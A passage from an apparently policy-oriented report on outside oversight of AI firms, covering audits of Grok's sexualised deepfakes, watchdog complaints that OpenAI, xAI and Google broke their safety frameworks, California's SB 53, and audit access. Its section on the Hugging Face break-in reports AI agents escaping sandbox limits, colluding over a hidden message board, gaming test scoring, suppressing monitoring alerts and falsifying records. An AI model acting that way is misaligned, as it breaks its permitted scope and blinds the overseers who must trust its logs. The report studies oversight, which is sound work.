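| 2–3 | News reports of victims' complaints | French ministers reported the images to prosecutors |
| 5 | AI Forensics' first analysis | Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X |
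| 7–9 | An hourly count, and reports of more explicit images on Grok's website | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. X limited Grok's public image replies to paying users |
| 10–12 | | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation |
| 14 | | California opened an investigation. X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes |
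| 22 | CCDH's and the Times's estimates | |
| 23–26 | | 35 US state attorneys general called on xAI to stop the deepfakes. The Commission announced its own investigation |

The estimate of three million images became the best-known number of the episode, but it came out eight days after X's second restriction, too late to have caused it or to have prompted the investigations in France, Britain and California. AI Forensics' analysis came early enough to influence some of these decisions, but it was one of many reports that week. On 6 January, the day after the analysis appeared, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) already described criticism from governments around the world. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports" of undressed people and sexualised children as the reason for its investigation, according to *Ofcom Investigates Elon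 Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026). The complaints and journalism alone would very likely have been enough to start these cases.

The hourly count came from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that over 24 hours she identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The figure for other leading sites of this kind was 79, according to TechSpot. Comparisons like this made it hard to dismiss the images as a few users' misconduct. X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. But Grok produced millions of such images in under two weeks in response to plain requests, so its design is at least part of the problem.

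The counts also let people check Musk's statements. On 14 January he wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. CCDH's 101 images do not strictly contradict him, because its definition did not require nudity, but they show that his denial left out sexualised images of children who were not naked.

The official cases have moved slowly. Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in February, and Musk did not attend a hearing in April. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about three weeks. In June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Ofcom (2026), which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. In December, Vergnolle still saw the Commission's investigation as an unresolved test of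 whether Europe can enforce the Digital Services Act. A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week, but she asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes findings from June 2026 that the images persisted about five months after X announced its restrictions.

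### How users divide the work

In a user-driven audit, ordinary users of a system find and document its faults together. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Kingsley, 2023) summarises a study of four such cases. In one, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping software tended to centre white people and cut Black people out. Others tested it with their own pictures, posted the results and built on each other's theories. Most participants wrote a single tweet, but together they drew enough attention that Twitter audited the software.

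Users suspected that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men. They could not test the system directly, but married couples compared their limits. After a famous person tweeted about it, New York's state government audited the bank behind the card. A few users thought that Portrait AI, an app that turned selfies into old-fashioned portraits, changed people's race. The app was as easy to test as Twitter's cropping, but no celebrity or news outlet took up the complaint, and most users kept sharing their portraits.

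Kingsley suggests that many people writing one tweet each might achieve more than a comprehensive statistical audit. Four cases are weak evidence for that, particularly because researchers are more likely to hear about complaints that spread. A complaint can also attract attention without being correct. In both the Twitter and Apple Card cases, the crowd prompted an audit, which somebody with better access then had to carry out.

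It took no skill to notice what Grok was doing, because victims received the altered pictures as replies to their own posts. Nobody had to design a test either, since the abusers typed the requests themselves and X displayed each request next to the result. Journalists and politicians spread the news. Specialists contributed by measuring the scale, which no victim could have judged from her own replies. Kingsley describes evidence scattered over several hundred conversations in each of her cases, and sampling is a way to overcome that problem.

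Volunteers could do this kind of measurement. *Grok Unleashed* credits a single researcher, who published three days after collecting the data, and commercial AI models did most of the sorting. But the work has legal risks that a volunteer would be unwise to take on alone. A random sample of these images may contain illegal pictures of children, and CCDH took precautions to avoid seeing such material. Collecting posts in bulk can also lead to a lawsuit. Musk's company sued CCDH in 2023 over data CCDH had gathered from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into similar images.

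All of this depended on the decision to make Grok's replies on X public by default. Most chatbots answer in private, and users choose what to share. If xAI had offered the same feature only in its app, victims might have learned of the pictures only when someone sent them on, or never, and outsiders would have had no public images to sample. Outsiders would have needed xAI's records, and the Digital Services Act's data-access rules would not have helped them because, as AI Forensics notes, the Act did not cover Grok's own website and app.

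## The Midas Project checks AI companies against their own safety rules

xAI is one of several AI companies that have published safety frameworks. A safety framework describes how a company will test its models and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Outsiders can't see most of that testing, but they can compare a company's framework with what it publishes about each new model.

The Midas Project, a small non-profit founded by Tyler Johnston, specialises in checking AI companies against their own safety policies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised governments that they would adopt such policies. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that companies had fallen short of their promises. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's own account of its findings, its Watchtower dashboard tracks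 changes to the major companies' safety policies and violations of them. Anyone can track changes by saving a dated copy of each policy and comparing it with the next version. The old copies matter because a company can replace the text on its website at any time.

One person, Zach Stein-Perlman, created AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on their safety practices. A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, said that people had discussed such a site for a while but nobody had been willing to build it.

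Neither project relies on a crowd of volunteers. In that respect, Midas is closer to Civio, the Spanish newsroom, than to Brazil's Serenata de Amor. But the basic task of checking a company against its own safety rules needs no special access, and a careful volunteer could do it in the evenings.

### What SB 53 requires

Before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law. SB 53 made some of the commitments in these frameworks binding. The law firm Jenner & Block's guide, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls it the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models.

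The main duties fall on large developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risks", such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. It must also describe how it protects its models from theft. Companies generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

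SB 53 lets companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a company violates SB 53 if it fails to publish a framework, doesn't follow the one it has published, or makes misleading statements about its compliance. Under New York's hiring-algorithm law, a missing document was not proof of a violation, because employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them. SB 53's revenue threshold makes it much clearer which companies have to publish.

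The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, enough to earn $1 million in less than half an hour. A long breach might count as several violations, and a public finding against a company could harm it more than the fine. But only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A watchdog that spots a violation of SB 53 can only report it and wait for the Attorney General to act, whereas Civio could take its own case to the Supreme Court.

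### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), says this was the first model the company was treating as "High" for cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that it could carry out serious attacks, but could not rule that out.

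A "High" rating triggers safety requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not met the requirement for safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the people who supervise it or sabotaging their research. The press had reported the allegation by 10 February, five days after the release.

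The disagreement is about one row of a table in the framework:

| Column | What it contains for "High" cybersecurity | Does it mention autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | No |
| Associated risk | More attacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls might undermine its handling of every other risk | Yes |
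| Safeguards | OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, at its "High" standard, "for large-scale internal deployment" | No |

Long-range autonomy means that a model can complete a long series of actions, enough to carry out something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards are necessary only for a model that has both this ability and a "High" rating, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and might lead readers to think the rating alone was enough to require the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

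The critics replied that the text was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the non-profit Encode, which had backed SB 53, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher said that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

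OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The row's only stated reason for worrying about a misaligned model is the risk that depends on autonomy, and under the framework, staff are supposed to start by identifying plausible ways a harm could occur. If a model can't act alone for long, a safeguard against it doing so may seem pointless.

The critics' reading is still the more natural one. The safeguard already has one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added a second about autonomy. Another table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a "High" rating in any category, so the line about cybersecurity would add very little if OpenAI is right.

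*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside post on AI Lab Watch from before the dispute, also supports the critics, though not completely. It interpreted the 2025 framework as making a "High" cybersecurity rating trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but qualified this with "probably".

Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have argued that the model lacked the autonomy to cause severe harm if it was misaligned. The framework allows this argument, listed as "Lack of Autonomous Capability", but OpenAI would have had to make it in a formal Safeguards Report, with evidence. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also says that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for such a report.

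The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. The system card says results on simulated attacks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government institute saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular tested it on planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts had confirmed the model did not show long-range autonomy, and that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

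OpenAI therefore probably did not follow the framework as written, but the documents can't show how much danger this created. The requirement also concerned the model's use inside the company, which some descriptions of the complaint obscure by mentioning only the model's release. Outsiders could read the rule, but they couldn't inspect how OpenAI's staff were using the model or what the unpublished safeguards were.

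### A broken limit at xAI and a missing evaluation at Google

xAI's rule was much easier to check because it contained a number. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%.

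AI Lab Watch noticed this first. The Information was the first news outlet to report it, drawing on xAI's own documents and quoting Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". According to Gallagher, xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. xAI could reasonably have written an exception for coding models into the policy, but claiming one after failing the test makes the limit meaningless.

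SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so this was a breach of a voluntary policy. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. That figure must be the dishonesty rate, though Gallagher calls it an honesty rate, because a model that was honest only 49% of the time would have failed. The score doesn't show whether xAI made the model more honest in general or only improved its score on this test.

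The case against Google depends on an inference. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about a question. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", which this one seems to have done.

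The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When Midas asked again, Google added that it had carried out further evaluations and that these had shown the update to be safe for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published separate safety documentation for it. Midas suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

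That would explain the jump in scores, but Midas hasn't proved it. The lack of a published evaluation also doesn't prove that Google skipped one. Only Google's internal records could settle either question, and a watchdog has no right to see them.

### What the Attorney General did

In February, Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the complaint against OpenAI. A representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. It could be investigating privately, but so far the complaint has not led to a ruling on what the disputed text means.

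The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that month that experts were asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, the same ones Midas had said were missing. The break-in involved different, experimental models, so it doesn't prove the February complaint right. But it did show that the risk was real and that Midas had drawn attention to an important safeguard five months earlier.

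On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53, but that law could still play a part in the case because unfair-competition claims in California can rest on violations of other laws. The complaint opens with the attack on Hugging Face and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

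There is no good evidence that the suit draws on the watchdogs' work. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The Midas Project's complaint may have helped familiarize officials with the issue, but a two-and-a-half-day attack on another company would have attracted their attention anyway.

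OpenAI has also changed its position on the law. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the break-in, it asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and testing. Again, the break-in is a more likely cause of this change than the February complaint. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the head of an AI software company who thinks such rules may be necessary but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

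### Subpoenas to critics

Comparing public documents costs little, but groups that criticise a large company can face legal costs. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on the Midas Project, Encode and several other non-profits that had criticised it. It did so as part of its court case with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business.

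Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. That is a fair question for a defendant, since a rival could use a supposedly independent group against it. But Johnston said that Musk had not funded Midas, and that the subpoena also sought its communications about the restructuring with journalists, former OpenAI employees and congressional offices. OpenAI could have investigated the funding without requesting all those messages. Sources inside a company are less likely to talk to a watchdog if they think the company may later obtain what they wrote.

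A subpoena is a burden even for a group with nothing to hide. Someone has to find a lawyer, search through old messages and work out what the law requires the group to hand over. OpenAI has lawyers for this, but in a group of a few people it takes time away from their main work. Johnston also said the subpoena had made it very hard for Midas to buy insurance against claims over what it published. Without insurance, a single lawsuit could close the organisation.

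The Midas Project kept publishing and brought its GPT-5.3-Codex complaint a few months later. A lone volunteer might reasonably have given up. The safe harbour that researchers have proposed for people who test AI models would not have protected Midas, which had only read documents and commented on them.

### How a company can weaken its own rules

This method tests a company only against what it has published, so a company with a vague framework is hard to catch breaking it, however dangerous its models are. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows, and reaches the conclusion in its title. According to the AI Lab Watch post, the framework also "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be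 that a safeguard works. The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, although OpenAI must announce this publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

SB 53 allows companies to revise their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons. Companies can also put their detailed promises in one document and their legal obligations in another. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher criticises the new document for defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the older policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design that policy,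 said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had given in to it.

OpenAI took a similar step on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the Midas complaint. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's framework under SB 53. It defines a level of cyber capability in almost the same words as the "High" rating that GPT-5.3-Codex received, but reaching that level has quite different consequences.

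| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks ("High") | Removes the same obstacles, to the benefit of small organisations ("Tier 2") |
| Required response | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and security controls, each at a "High" standard | "Appropriate" measures that reduce risks to "acceptable levels" |
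| What a critic would have to prove | A required safeguard was missing | The measures were inappropriate, or the remaining risk was unacceptable |

The Midas Project would have found it much harder to bring its February complaint under the second document, because OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable and an outsider can't show that it decided wrongly without seeing its internal assessment. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But if OpenAI now breaks one of those extra promises, a watchdog may no longer be able to call it a violation of SB 53, unless the company has also misled the public.

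A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. It may want to try ambitious rules without risking a fine whenever it falls short, and OpenAI also needed a text that would satisfy European requirements. There is no evidence that the complaint prompted the new framework, but whatever the reason for it, outsiders now have less to check.

Watchdogs can unintentionally reward companies for making fewer promises if they publicise only the broken ones. xAI exposed itself to criticism by setting a numerical limit and then publishing a score above it, and OpenAI did so by explaining in its system card how it interpreted its own rule. A company that had promised nothing specific, or had not disclosed its results, would have given the watchdogs nothing to report. AI Lab Watch partly avoids this problem by also rating companies' safety practices, so a company with no commitments still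 gets a poor rating.

Outsiders could oversee AI companies more effectively if the companies didn't write their own safety standards. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where an independent board, overseen by a federal regulator, sets the rules that auditors apply. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best rules. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think the companies should either, and favours a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which the government would set the goals and licensed private bodies would work out how to meet them. No such body exists yet. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

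## OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the limits of outside access

The Midas Project could check whether OpenAI followed its safety rules because OpenAI had published them. But when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, almost all the evidence was in the two companies' private logs. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and should not have had internet access or contact with one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack that reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the scoring.

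### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed a system of autonomous agents. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used an AI model on its own computers to reconstruct the timeline within hours. It had far better evidence than any volunteer could hope to get, but it still did not know which model was behind the agents or who was responsible.

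OpenAI did not know either, although it had received several warnings. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test but decided not to stop the test |
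| 5 July | A second alert led OpenAI to take a compromised system offline. Testing resumed two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public about the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and made the connection |
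| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by combining their evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but did not mention this in its disclosure of 16 July.

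OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack. Outsiders could do more after both companies had announced the incident. Simon Willison, an independent developer, explained it using three public documents: a May paper about the hacking test and the two companies' announcements. His explanation was useful to readers, but it could include only what the companies had chosen to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were still asking OpenAI for details, and that OpenAI had promised a report without saying when. A few days later Hugging Face published a 23-page account, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own, according to Fortune. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded records with little success. It adds that Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German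 website, so journalists can sometimes uncover such events, but only months later.

### The terms of METR's investigation

The only outsiders who examined the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI and published their own findings came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

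They agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI had asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

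The researchers could not query the main model involved, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own staff could not use it either. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the scope and terms of the work. METR's private draft quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

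METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed the models because OpenAI had supplied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Nobody could read that much in six days, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR caught several errors by the agents doing the analysis, expects it missed others, and could not rule out that those agents had deliberately misled it.

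METR found a way to check whether OpenAI had given it everything. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected, and provided a larger set after METR pointed out the gaps. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. The people who donated their SCHUFA credit reports had no comparable way to find out what the company had left out.

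### What the investigators found

OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had already worked out the answers but expected an automated grader to disqualify them for getting those answers in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours beforehand, over 90% joined in anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". About 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified. These were small experiments, but they are worrying for anyone who hopes to oversee AI through its logs. An outsider testing the public version of ChatGPT could not have learned any of this.

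The investigation revealed much less about OpenAI itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the critics in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Public information about the missed alerts comes from OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication and had not agreed to verify. METR had called for a broader kind of investigation into such incidents, which it thought could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, this would include tracing the behaviour back to training and judging whether the developer's remedies would work.

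METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. A volunteer with no access to lose would have felt less of this pressure but would not have had the transcripts.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The law's definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, and the break-in hurt nobody. The definition also generally excludes what a model does during an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated at the time.

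Legislators had narrowed the law before passing it. A California Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that restricted some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Another amendment exempted risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules, so that only the state receives summaries, in confidence. San Francisco Public Press reported at the time that lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents.

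An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits of leading developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test that now, but mandatory audits would at least have given outsiders access to OpenAI without an invitation.

### The case for professional auditors

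Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that public information was not enough to judge a frontier developer. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a safety test, so readers can't tell whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some details have to stay secret to protect users or prevent theft, and others make sense only to specialists. They also warned that a model can cause harm without reaching the public, as happened six months later.

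Brundage and colleagues propose that independent professionals examine confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do. This material could include the model's internals, training records, records of how computing power is allocated, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors might read the most sensitive items on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

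| Level | What auditors need | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them. They can judge mainly a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
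| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and procedures, with few assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access and verification to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at OpenAI does not fit neatly into this scheme because it was an inquiry into one incident. It was probably closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2. METR's researchers read raw transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but the agreed questions did not cover how the company was run.

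A volunteer group can't provide even AAL-1 without a company's cooperation. Higher levels also require money, secure facilities and people who can work on audits nearly full time. Several of the paper's co-authors belong to organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they stand to benefit if professional auditing grows. Still, the Hugging Face case supports their main point, because the important facts were all confidential.

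### Companies that choose their own examiners

The strongest reason to doubt professional auditors is that they need the goodwill of the companies they examine. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises might carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was for company employees to watch the evaluators work.

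The fear is reasonable, since someone who has seen how one developer trains its models could be very useful to another. But the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones that reveal a danger. OpenAI, for instance, redacted some of METR's explanation of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved in the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, and a company can decline to invite a difficult evaluator back.

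Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. These critics suspect evaluators of exaggerating the danger, whereas those concerned about dependence on companies for access worry that evaluators will play it down.

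Reviewers who are given access to a company's evidence don't always reach a favourable verdict. In May 2026, after receiving non-public evidence, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

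Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. Even with these safeguards, companies could refuse auditors access unless a law required them to grant it.

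Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of verification because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but an AI auditor would often have to give a private judgement. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can weigh it. If they did, volunteers would have much more to work with, although trade secrets would remain an obstacle.

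### How much access does an audit need?

Researchers had argued for years about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. Casper and colleagues call it insufficient, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls it a minimum. These views are compatible, since a minimum may still be too little. An auditor needs to know how much worse a particular test becomes without inside access, and whether anything else can make up for it.

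Earlier evidence was mixed on how much deeper access helps auditors. In one exercise, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered an objective its developers had hidden in it, while a team with only ordinary access did not. In another study, lie detectors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those without it. Goyal, Cen and Ho cite both results and try to measure the trade-off directly in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

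They used a small neural network, called a probe, to stand in for the auditor. The probe learned from examples with known answers and then judged new ones. The researchers varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it got, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers, and users normally cannot see the values in the intermediate, or "hidden", layers. More access meant seeing more of these layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

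| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion) |
| Range of access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then six hidden layers |
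| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | At least 100 and at most 3,000 for each model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What mattered most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access, but mainly to one hidden layer |

#### Fairness

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15. New York's bias audits compare similar rates, but as a ratio.

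A larger probe reduced the average error in this estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense, because the gap is a fact about the model's outputs, which a black-box tester can already see. Consider an auditor who just counts approvals, and suppose the model approves about half of each group. With n queries split equally, the typical sampling error of the gap is:

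√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

That is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Inspecting the model's internals is a poor substitute for running more queries.

#### Manipulated answers

The second task simulated a dishonest developer. The auditor submitted one case, but the developer returned the model's answer to a different case, chosen so that the prediction changed while the model's apparent confidence stayed about the same. The probe had to distinguish these answers from honest ones.

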